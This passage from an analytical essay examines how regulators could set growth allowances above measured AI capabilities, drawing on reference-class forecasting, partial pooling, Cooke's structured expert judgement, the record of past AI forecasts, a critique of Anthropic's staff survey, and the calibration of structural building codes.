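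Transport costs are also far more stable than AI. Flyvbjerg found that overruns had stayed high and roughly constant for 70 years, which made old projects comparable to new ones. He advised planners to reduce an uplift only on firm evidence that overruns were falling. Transport planners also had many cases to draw on, and later research added data from more than 6,500 projects, according to the Department for Transport's *Peer review of optimism bias research report*. Even so, the 2004 data probably left out some of the worst overruns, because managers of those projects had a reason to withhold their figures. Flyvbjerg therefore concluded that the uplifts were on the low side.

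Flyvbjerg suggests that a reference class normally needs at least ten projects. The largest of ten overruns has an 89% chance of reaching the 80th percentile, but only a 40% chance of reaching the 95th. That minimum suits fields where one budget failure in five can be tolerable, but an AI developer can't use it for thresholds that concern mass-casualty weapons.

### One developer's releases or everybody's

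A developer's own past releases are the most similar cases. Largely the same staff trained and tested them, and if those staff tend to miss some of what a model can do, they will probably do so again. But each developer has very few releases at the frontier. Of the 13 record-setting reasoning models on Epoch's list, ten came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. A company can also change faster than the industry, since one decision about how to train models can make its older releases a poor guide.

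Pooling all developers gives 23 records, or 168 models if the analyst accepts small ones. These models use similar hardware, draw on the same published research and are scored on benchmarks that put them on one scale. These similarities also mean that every company's growth allowance can fail in the same half-year, when a new method such as reasoning spreads through the industry.

The mix of developers in the class also changes over time. Of the first seven non-reasoning records in Epoch AI's table, from March 2023 to October 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic set three each and Google DeepMind set one. OpenAI then set most of the records in the reasoning period, so the recent trend for "all developers" may be a poor guide to the progress of a company that adopts the same methods later.

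Developers' own accounts of their progress also differ. METR put Anthropic's rate in November 2026 at about twice its earlier level. A few weeks before, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although some components of the work were becoming automated. The news site Decrypt reported in October that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, and Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

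On Epoch's public index, the model was close to the industry's old trend. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the issue of *The Epoch Brief* for 23 October, gave it 166, level with Claude Fable 5.1, when the line through the 13 reasoning records stood at about 167. (The score comes from the revised index and the line from the old one, so the comparison is rough.)

A single growth allowance would fit neither company. Anthropic now gains 14.5 points every six months. Suppose Google DeepMind gains 7.6, which was Anthropic's rate before its acceleration. An allowance set at the average, about 11 points, would be roughly 3.5 points too high for Google DeepMind and 3.5 too low for Anthropic.

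It may be unclear which group a company belongs to. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to design, train and debug its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also linked it to the company's faster release schedule. The interview and the October report could both be right, because AI can help a great deal with parts of the work before the whole process speeds up. Something may also have changed in the weeks between them. An analyst could defend classing Google DeepMind as either a steady or an accelerating developer, and the choice would change the growth allowance by several points.

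### Errors of past AI forecasts

A growth allowance is a forecast of AI progress, so the errors of earlier forecasts are a natural comparison class. There are many forecasts, but few have a later measurement on the same scale. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes four comparisons, using data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. Extrapolated time horizons at 80% success, derived from the models' ECI scores, were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Those in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, were 111 and 114 times the same figures.

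These are overestimates of about five and almost seven doublings. An allowance exists to cover underestimates, so fitting it to these four cases alone would wrongly make it negative. The ratios combine any error in predicting how fast models would improve with the difference between benchmark tasks, which a computer can mark as right or wrong, and the messier work inside a company. That difference is irrelevant to a developer whose threshold and measurement both use benchmark horizons.

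The ratios also depend on which models the analyst matches. Naam's ratio of 33 comes from comparing the extrapolation with the internal data for the same models. Comparing the estimated frontier horizon on 1 September (26.7 hours) with OpenAI's internal figure gives a ratio of 133.

All four ratios come from two forecasting methods and two companies, so they count as fewer than four independent observations. Naam could use little data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable figures, so the comparison class leaves out the developer with the largest measured acceleration. Other forecasts erred in the opposite direction. Cotra's January 2026 forecast of time horizons soon looked too low, and so did Greenblatt's range for the speedup of AI progress. The choice of which forecasts to include can make the typical error positive or negative, and people write about the forecasts that failed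 badly. Naam grants that the forecasters under criticism had in many cases been "stunningly accurate".

Most of these forecasts also covered much longer periods than the three to six months between assessments. A large error over several years is weak evidence about the likely error over the next few months.

### Jumps in other technologies

Breaks such as the arrival of reasoning models are too rare in AI's own record to give a useful frequency. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, looked for jumps in 38 historical trends from 21 areas, including bridge spans, explosives and book production. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, the size of a jump is the number of years by which it came early:

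(new value − last value) / past yearly rate − years elapsed.

If a trend has been rising by 2 units a year and then goes from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. The researchers called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large. They called a jump robust if they judged that it clearly departed from a well-formed trend.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* reports 88 jumps of at least ten years of progress, of which 39 were large. Nuclear weapons, for example, advanced the energy released per weight of explosive by about 7,000 years of progress at once. Fourteen jumps, caused by ten events, were both large and robust, and they occurred in 12 of the 38 trends (32%). The group says the list could change by an entry or two but would be surprised if it changed by more than three.

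This definition is much too coarse for a capability allowance, because AI moves so fast that an unexpected jump worth only months of progress can be dangerous. At 14.2 points a year, a ten-year jump on Epoch's index would be 142 points, about three times the distance from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's o1 was more than two years ahead of its trend and would not have counted. The two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition, had no ten-year jumps either, though the image recognition trend had only two years of earlier data.

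An analyst who still wants a rate from the study has to choose whether to measure it per year or per record. AI Impacts reports an average of 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year, and also that such jumps made up 1.4% of new data points in an average trend. The yearly rate implies a 0.05% chance of such a jump over the next six months. The per-record rate implies a chance of almost 5%, if record-setting models keep arriving every 53 days. The two estimates differ nearly a hundredfold, though both come from the same 14 jumps.

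The type of trend matters too. AI Impacts (2015, revised 2021) found large jumps in 11 of 16 trends that tracked a feature of a product, but in none of the six that tracked a proxy for a product's performance. An index of benchmark scores looks more like a proxy, which suggests that large jumps are less likely, but finding none in six trends is consistent with a true rate of up to 39%.

These trends are not a random sample, because the researchers went looking for jumps. On its methods page, AI Impacts (2019) describes the cases as "heavily skewed" towards large discontinuities, and it treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* covers a second sample, in which 12 of 50 technologies had a "big" discontinuity. If a third of those 12 passed the stricter test for large and robust jumps, the rate would be 8% instead of 32%.

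Whether a jump exists can depend on the trend line fitted to the data. The researchers found 17 moderate jumps across the tonnage and displacement of the Royal Navy's largest ships when they treated progress as linear or exponential, but none when they used a hyperbola, which steepens faster than an exponential. Using historical jumps therefore still requires choosing a trend line, and the AI data could not settle that choice either.

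The study is more useful for showing how growth rates changed after some of the jumps. The flight speed record rose by 16 mph a year before the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft in 1956 and by 129 mph a year afterwards. The highest temperature at which any material superconducts rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before its jump and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Reasoning models also brought both a jump and faster growth. A few examples can't show how often this happens, but they give a regulator some reason to re-estimate the growth rate after a surprise instead of only adding the new score to the old trend.

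### Combining one developer's data with everybody's

An analyst doesn't have to choose between a narrow class and a wide one. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the two:

estimate = w × (the developer's own average) + (1 − w) × (the average across developers),

where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true averages across developers, σ is the standard deviation of cases within one developer, and n is the number of cases from that developer. A developer's own data get more weight when it has more cases or when developers differ a lot.

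Partial pooling can give a country's own cases much more weight than they would get if all the cases were treated as one group. Suppose average overruns vary half as much between countries as individual overruns vary within a country. The three British railways would then get 43% of the weight in an estimate for British rail, although they are only 7% of Flyvbjerg's rail class. The 128 British road projects would get 97% of the weight in an estimate for British roads, because with so many domestic cases a planner hardly needs foreign ones.

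For AI, METR estimates that recent progress was 1.9 times the earlier rate at Anthropic and 1.4 times the earlier rate across all developers. These are ratios, so averaging their logarithms makes sense. The term σ²/n is then the squared uncertainty of Anthropic's figure. If developers' true rates vary by as much as that uncertainty, w is one half and the combined estimate is √(1.9 × 1.4), or about 1.6. Expected growth over six months becomes 12.4 points, between the 14.5 for Anthropic alone and the 10.7 for all developers.

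The weight of one half is an assumption, and a handful of developers is too few to estimate it precisely. Even if researchers knew the true rates of four developers exactly, and the standard deviation among them matched the uncertainty in Anthropic's figure, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying standard deviation, τ, would run from 0.57 to 3.7 times that value. The weight on Anthropic's data could then be anywhere from 24% to 93%, and the combined estimate anywhere from 1.5 to 1.9, a range that covers most of the distance between the two starting figures.

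The two figures also share data, because the estimate for all developers includes Anthropic's models. An error in Anthropic's scores would affect both, so their combination is less certain than the formula implies. The overlap may also hide a larger difference between companies. If the 1.4 were a logarithmic average in which Anthropic's models had half the weight, the other developers' rate would be 1.03, or almost no acceleration. If they had a quarter of the weight, it would be 1.26. METR's calculation was not a simple average of this kind, but a rate of 1.03 would fit Google DeepMind's report of steady progress.

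Pooling has its largest effect on a cautious estimate. METR's 95% interval for Anthropic, 1.5 to 2.8, corresponds to a standard error of about 0.16 in natural logarithms. This puts the 95th percentile for Anthropic's rate at about 2.5 times the earlier rate, or 19 points of growth in six months. If Anthropic's own estimate and the average for all developers each get half the weight, and the average is treated as exactly known, the 95th percentile falls to just under 2.0 times, or 15 points. This four-point reduction depends on a spread between developers that nobody has measured, and it applies to the company whose models appear to be improving fastest. A regulator could let pooling raise a developer's allowance but not lower it. The allowance would then no longer have a stated failure rate, but it would be less likely to be too small.

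## Expert judgement in place of data

An analyst who pools data from several developers has to know how much those developers differ. No record yet supplies that number, or most of the others that an allowance depends on, so someone has to estimate them by judgement. In structured elicitation, analysts ask experts for probabilities and combine the answers by a rule chosen beforehand. They might ask by how many points the highest capability found in the next six months (C) will exceed today's measurement (M). Each expert gives a probability distribution for the error, C − M, and the 95th percentile of the combined distribution becomes the allowance.

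### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model in the late 1980s. Hanea and Nane's *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* describes it as the best-known method that evaluates experts' performance before combining their answers. European and American regulators have used it for nuclear safety, and scientists used it during the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

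Besides the questions they care about, the analysts ask the experts around ten seed questions. The analysts already know the answers to these, or soon will, but the experts don't. For every question, each expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These three numbers divide the possible answers into four bands, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If the expert's probabilities are accurate, the true answers to the seed questions should fall into the bands in roughly those proportions.

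The calibration score measures how far they depart from them. Let pᵢ be the four stated probabilities and sᵢ the share of true answers that fell into each band. The discrepancy is

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ),

where an empty band contributes zero. For an accurate expert and N independent seed questions, 2N × I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the chance that such a variable is at least as large as the observed value:

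calibration = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × I(s, p)).

Suppose an expert answers ten questions. Four of the true values lie above the expert's 95th percentile, three lie in each middle band and none lies below the 5th percentile. Then I = 0.4 ln(0.4/0.05) + 2 × 0.3 ln(0.3/0.45) = 0.588, and 2N × I is 11.8. The score is about 0.008, so an accurate expert would do this badly less than 1% of the time. An expert with one true value in each outer band and four in each middle band scores 0.83, the highest score possible with ten questions.

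This score tests an expert's probabilities, which is different from calibrating an allowance. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, prefer the term "statistical accuracy" to "calibration" because engineers tend to assume that calibrating experts means adjusting them like instruments.

An expert could score well by giving very wide ranges, so the analysts also score information. For each question, they take a range that covers all the experts' answers and compare the expert's distribution with one spread evenly across it. The score is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the expert's distribution gives to band i and rᵢ is the share of the range that lies in that band. If an expert's median is in the middle of the range and the 5th and 95th percentiles are equally far from it, the score is 0 when those two percentiles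 span 90% of the range, 0.37 when they span half of it and 1.76 when they span a tenth.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the analysts choose the cut-off that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seed questions. Calibration scores vary by orders of magnitude and information scores usually by a factor of a few, so the weights depend mostly on calibration. If the expert with a calibration score of 0.008 had an information score of 1.6, and the expert with a calibration score of 0.83 had an information score of 0.8, their weights would be 2% and 98%.

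### Whether performance weights help

*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) reports on 49 studies since 2006, in fields from volcanology to food prices after Brexit. Only 133 of the 516 experts would pass the calibration test at the 5% level. Most panels had one or two experts who would pass. The best and worst scores in a panel usually differed by a factor of 10,000 or more.

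Performance weighting looks better than it is when analysts test it on the same seed questions they used to set the weights. On that test, it beat equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined. In a fairer test, analysts set the weights on 80% of the seed questions, score the result on the rest, and average over every possible split (45 splits for ten questions). On this test, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies, and Cooke and colleagues later put the count at 42 of 49.

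Performance weighting's advantage came from narrower distributions. On questions left out of the weighting, the performance-weighted combinations had an average calibration score of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Both scores are respectable, but the difference matters for a safety allowance because a range that is too narrow does more harm than one that is too wide. A regulator worried about mass-casualty weapons could therefore reasonably prefer equal weights.

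The decision analyst Robert Clemen started the dispute over this evidence in 2008 by asking whether performance weights worked on questions that had not been used to set them. In his preliminary check of 14 studies, they did better in nine, which could easily be chance. Later critics found that performance weighting lost some of its advantage on such questions.

Cooke and colleagues replied with a different test. They shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times, which should make no difference if some experts score better only by luck. The real panel's average calibration exceeded that of 95% of the shuffled panels in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the 2.5 or so expected from luck alone.

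This is good evidence that experts differ in skill, but it doesn't show that ten or so questions can identify the skilled ones. In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, the analysts recalculated the weights for all 560 ways of choosing 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and seven of them went from none of the weight to all of it depending on which questions were chosen. Cooke and colleagues accept that their cross-validation "validates the performance weighting method, but not a specific PW combination", and an allowance would depend on one specific combination. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both reviews, although critics have worked with the same database.

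How analysts combine experts' answers can matter as much as the weights. Suppose one expert thinks Anthropic will gain 7.6 points in the next six months, its rate before the recent acceleration, and another thinks it will gain 14.5. Each gives a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The average of their two 95th percentiles is 13.5 points. If the analysts average the distributions instead, the 95th percentile is 16.4, and an allowance of 13.5 would fail 37% of the time under that combined distribution. Averaging percentiles is easier and common, but Colson and Cooke report that its results failed the 5% calibration test in 18 of 33 studies.

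### Delphi and the Sheffield method

Other methods are designed to build consensus. In Delphi, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, a coordinator collects anonymous estimates from experts, sends them all a summary of the answers and reasons, and asks for revised estimates, usually over two or more rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague.

In the Sheffield method, experts write down their own judgements, discuss them with a facilitator, and then agree on the probability distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion. This suits problems where each expert knows a different part, such as when one understands how a model was trained and another understands how users build tools around it.

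Neither method requires seed questions, which helps when good ones are scarce. But agreement among experts is not evidence that they are accurate, and a group whose members have persuaded each other to accept a narrow range may be less reliable than one that still disagrees.

### How experts have done on AI capability

In early 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters about AI and biological risk. One question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for help with experiments that have gone wrong. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most participants thought this wouldn't happen until after 2030. Testing with the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3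 had already matched that team by April 2025.

The experts were off by more than five years on a capability they considered dangerous. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached this level.

Forecasters in an older tournament also underestimated AI progress. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) answered questions about the future, including the future of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* graded the questions settled by 2025. On four measures of AI progress, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did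 that July. The participants overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Across all the settled questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple extrapolation of current trends.

People who followed AI closely made better predictions over one year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* graded predictions made by 421 people around the end of 2024. Most were junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. The last column of the table divides the actual gain by the gain that the median forecaster expected. For the four percentage scores, gains are in log-odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), because a point is harder to gain near the top of the scale than in the middle.

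| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Actual gain ÷ expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.9 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.5 |

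The errors run in both directions, and the largest underestimate was in hacking, an area where a developer might set a threshold. The survey also covered OpenAI's own risk ratings, which are close to the threshold crossings that an allowance is supposed to anticipate. The median forecasts were a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. If the three were independent, the forecasts implied a 12% chance of this, which is low but not strong evidence that the forecasts were poor.

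Forecasts for 2026 have mostly been too low again. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel surveyed between 20 April and 11 May predicted the longest time horizon at 80% success that AI would reach by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. The longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but on 8 May METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the increase the panel expected by the end of the year had therefore appeared before the survey closed, though some of it came from a delay in measuring a model that already existed.

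Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern in mathematics. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most of the same panel made. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated, computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem.

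The main exception is a group that had expected even faster progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, graded their own scenario in February and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had described. By the summer, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had raised the figure to 70–90%. Then METR published its estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this estimate implied AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4%.

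Forecasts of practical help to novices have instead been too high. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the language models of mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict the results. The median forecast was that 27% of the group with language models would complete all three tasks, but only 5.2% did (four of 77), compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group (five of 76). The 95% interval for the group with language models was about 1% to 13%, so even the superforecasters' median of 16% was too high, and the virologists, who knew most about the work, predicted 40%.

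A model could match top virologists on a written test years earlier than experts forecast, while models of the same generation gave novices no measurable help in a laboratory. Thresholds for biological weapons usually concern this kind of practical help. Correcting for the experts' past errors would make an allowance larger if it were measured in benchmark points and smaller if measured in rates of laboratory success.

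A correction fitted to one year can also fail in the next. In January 2026, Cotra predicted on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the top score on Epoch's index would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of the year. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on 9 November, so the top score had risen about one and a half times as fast as predicted, even after subtracting a point for Epoch's change of method. In August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) had estimated that practical milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than Cotra expected, with mathematics well ahead but event planning roughly on track. A regulator could add half to Cotra's expected growth, but the same correction would have worsened Cotra's benchmark forecasts for 2025, which were already somewhat too high.

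### Anthropic's staff survey

The most consequential use of expert judgement about a capability threshold so far was much less structured. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so in February 2026 Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to conclude that the model could not automate the company's research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found several faults in the survey.

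METR considered the small sample a minor issue. It was more concerned about the wording of the central question, which asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements in tools. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so all 16 people would have given the same answer whether they put the chance at 40% or at zero. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

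Five of the 16 participants initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but noted that people may be more reluctant to give an alarming answer in conversation than on a form. Also, following up only the high answers can lower the result but not raise it. In a Delphi survey, by contrast, all participants revise their answers anonymously.

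The presentation may have influenced the answers too. Staff were told at the start of the survey that it was a main input to the decision about the threshold, and the central question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Wording also affects answers in large surveys. Saks (2026), in *The Validation Crisis*, a self-published critique of AI forecasting, notes that researchers' median dates differed by 60 to 105 years depending on whether the question was about machines that can do every task or about the full automation of labour.

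METR also doubted that staff could accurately judge the model's effect on their work. In its own 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them 19% slower. METR was especially sceptical that people who had spent little time with a model could judge how much its performance could improve with better tools. There are almost no data on this kind of post-release enhancement to correct their judgements.

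Seed questions would have helped with this last problem. Anthropic could have asked the same 16 people for percentiles on results it was about to measure, such as the next model's score on an internal test, and compared their answers with the results a few weeks later. The company already makes such forecasts, since it showed some to METR in the autumn.

### Seed questions from the same short record

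Cooke's method can score an expert with ten seed questions, far fewer than the 59 cases required to base an allowance on the largest past error. But seed questions about AI have to come from the same few years of progress as the record of past errors, so they share many of its faults.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If the four surprises in the earlier example were all coding benchmarks that rose because of one new training method, the expert made one mistake and the score counts it four times. If the ten questions carried only as much information as five, the expert's score would rise from 0.008 to 0.12 and pass the 5% test. Experts also remember past benchmark results, so analysts have to test them on unpublished results or on questions about the next few months.

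Weighting forecasters by their answers to seed questions raises the reference-class problem again, because the choice of questions can decide who gets more weight. Superforecasters did worse than experts at forecasting the AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament but better at forecasting the laboratory trial. An analyst would therefore give more weight to the experts if the seed questions were about benchmarks, but to the superforecasters if they were about laboratory trials.

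Good scores may also reflect conditions that are about to change. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that well-known AI forecasters earned their reputations largely by taking straight lines on logarithmic charts seriously, and that this skill doesn't carry over to politics or the economy. It may also fail when the capability trend breaks. Seed questions from a steady period reward people who extend the trend with narrow ranges, and those ranges are the most likely to miss when the trend changes.

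The people with the best information mostly work for the developers and may have a stake in the answer. They may still be good forecasters. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic, while superforecasters and most other experts had predicted slower progress than occurred. But a bold public forecast can attract investors, whereas an employee who says that a model has crossed a threshold may delay its release. Seed questions can't remove this bias, because an employee with no reason to distort an answer about next month's benchmark score may still have a reason to distort one about the threshold.

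The usual alternative to expert elicitation is judgement without numbers. Anthropic's officers called a model "sufficiently below" its threshold, and because they gave no number, no later measurement could show that they were wrong. Lifland and colleagues published a probability of less than 4%. It was a bad forecast, but publishing it let them see within days that their forecasting model needed fixing.

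A regulator can also check a panel fairly quickly if the experts give numbers. Suppose the regulator compares a panel's 95th percentiles with the results of 20 independent questions and rejects the panel if four or more results are higher. It would wrongly reject an accurate panel less than 2% of the time. If results actually exceeded a panel's 95th percentiles a quarter of the time, the regulator would reject that panel more than three-quarters of the time. The check would work less well if the questions were correlated, and it tests only the percentile that the experts gave. For a threshold where the tolerable failure rate is one in a thousand, the analysts would have to ask about a much rarer event, and 20 questions could not show whether the answer was accurate.

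## How structural codes set factors by matching past practice

Structural code writers also want failure rates far too low to check against a few dozen results. From the late 1960s, code writers in North America and Europe developed a way to set numerical safety factors without such a check. They used a rough statistical model to estimate how safe designs built under the old rules were, then chose new factors that would produce about the same level of safety more evenly across designs. Engineers call this calibration, but it is weaker than the calibration of an allowance defined earlier, because it carries over the old level of safety without establishing how often structures at that level fail.

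### Too few collapses to count

Until the 1960s, most codes relied on a single safety factor. An engineer calculated the stresses that the expected loads would cause and kept them below a fixed fraction of the material's strength. NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a retrospective by the engineer Bruce Ellingwood, gives the example of limiting stress to 60% of the level at which steel yields, which implies a safety factor of 5/3. Nobody knew the risk of failure at a factor of 5/3. Committees had chosen safety factors from experience and had generally lowered them over the past century.

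Gaps in these rules became clear after a series of disasters, including Hurricane Camille in 1969, the San Fernando earthquake in 1971 and the collapse of the Hartford Civic Arena roof under snow and freezing rain in 1978. The single factor also protected some structures much better than others. Engineers can calculate the weight of a concrete roof quite precisely, but they can't predict the heaviest snowfall of the next 50 years. If a heavy roof and a light one have the same safety factor, the light one is more likely to fail, because snow makes up more of its total load.

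The problem is worse when two loads oppose each other. *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58*, published in 1980 by the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), gives an example. A wall's weight presses down on its base with a stress of 400 pounds per square inch, while wind pulls up with 500. The net pull is 100, half of the 200 the material can take, so the wall seems to have a safety factor of two. But a wind load only 20% higher than expected raises the upward pull to 600 and the net pull to 200, which is enough to break the wall. Engineers have blamed this kind of error for the failure of cooling towers at Ferrybridge in England.

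Code writers couldn't fix these problems by counting failures. In *A Comparison of General Design and Load Requirements in Building Codes* (1999), Ellingwood defends matching past practice partly by arguing that usable data on structural failures are rare. Data on loads and strengths were more plentiful but still patchy. The Bureau mostly used two-parameter probability distributions because engineers almost never had enough data to estimate more than an average and a spread.

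### From old designs to new factors

The code writers began by giving each load and each strength an average and a coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. For a steel beam, the Bureau put the coefficient at 0.10 for the strength of the steel, 0.05 for the beam's dimensions and 0.06 for errors in the formula that predicts its capacity. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 0.13 for the beam as a whole.

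When data were scarce, the Bureau allowed engineers to estimate the range they expected to contain about 95% of values and take a quarter of its width as the standard deviation. For example, a range from 0.7 to 1.3 times the average gives a coefficient of variation of 0.15. This is a simple form of expert judgement, with no seed questions to check it.

They then calculated the safety of existing designs. If strength and load both follow lognormal distributions (their logarithms are normally distributed) and neither varies too much, the reliability index is

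β = ln(R̄/Q̄) / √(V_R² + V_Q²),

where R̄ is the average strength, Q̄ is the average load effect, and V_R and V_Q are their coefficients of variation. The index measures how far the average design is from failure, in standard deviations, so a higher β means a safer design.

Suppose designs under an old code have an average strength 2.0 times the average load, with coefficients of variation of 0.15 for strength and 0.20 for load. Then β = ln 2 / √(0.15² + 0.20²) = 0.693/0.25, or about 2.8. If the model were exactly right, about one design in 360 would fail. But engineers treat this probability as "notional", meaning that they use it to compare designs, not to forecast how many will collapse.

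Now suppose that the old code also requires a ratio of 2.0 for a more variable material, with a coefficient of variation of 0.25. The index for that material is only 2.2, and its notional chance of failure is more than five times as high. If the code writers adopt 2.8 as the target for both, the more variable material needs a ratio of

exp(2.77 × √(0.25² + 0.20²)) = 2.4.

The last step is to turn the ratios into partial factors, so that designers never have to calculate a probability. A code might multiply the average load by 1.5 for every material and reduce the average strength by a factor that depends on the material. The steadier material then needs a strength factor of 1.5/2.0, or 0.75, and the more variable one needs 1.5/2.43, or 0.62. (Real codes apply the factors to standard "nominal" values instead of averages, but the principle is the same.)

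### When errors in the model cancel

This procedure tolerates some bad data, because the code writers use the same model to judge the old designs and to set the new factors. If the load in the example really has a coefficient of variation of 0.30 rather than 0.20, the true index of the old designs is 2.1 rather than 2.8. The ratio for the steadier material is still 2.0, because a target of 2.8 under the wrong model gives the same ratio as a target of 2.1 under the right one.

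For the more variable material, the error cancels only partly. Under the right model, a ratio of 2.24 would match the old designs, so the wrong model's 2.43 makes structures about 8% stronger than necessary. If the code writers had taken 2.8 as an absolute requirement instead of deriving it from old designs, the correct ratio would have been 2.95, and 2.43 would have left structures 18% too weak.

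An error that affects only the new designs does not cancel, because the old designs in the less variable material contain no matching error. If the code writers assumed a coefficient of variation of 0.25 for the more variable material and the true value is 0.35, structures built from it will have a reliability index of 2.2 instead of 2.8. Calibration to past practice therefore works best when the new designs are subject to the same uncertainties as the old ones, in similar proportions. It is least reliable for a new material, an unfamiliar load or a new way of failing.

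### Canada's code of 1975

Siu, Parimi and Lind (1975), in *Practical Approach to Code Calibration*, described a procedure of this kind and applied it to the structural section proposed for the National Building Code of Canada that year. They specified a set of reference designs, which could differ for each limit state (a way a structure can become unfit for use, such as yielding or buckling). They chose factors to maintain predetermined levels of safety, measured with a safety index like β. The example covered four construction technologies and 11 limit states.

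The code used one set of load factors for steel, wood, concrete and other materials, so specialists in each material had to find strength factors to match. In *Limit States Basis for Cold-Formed Steel Design*, Parimi and Lind (1976) did this for cold-formed steel, thin sheet that manufacturers bend into shape without heating. They used two methods independently. One reproduced the weighted average safety factor of the old standard without using probabilities. The other set a target safety index for each type of design and minimised the average squared distance from those targets.

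The two methods agreed for yielding, the basic case, where the statistical model made little difference and the new factor's size came almost entirely from the old standard. The statistics are more useful when some designs are more variable than others, because an average safety factor can't show that some need a larger one.

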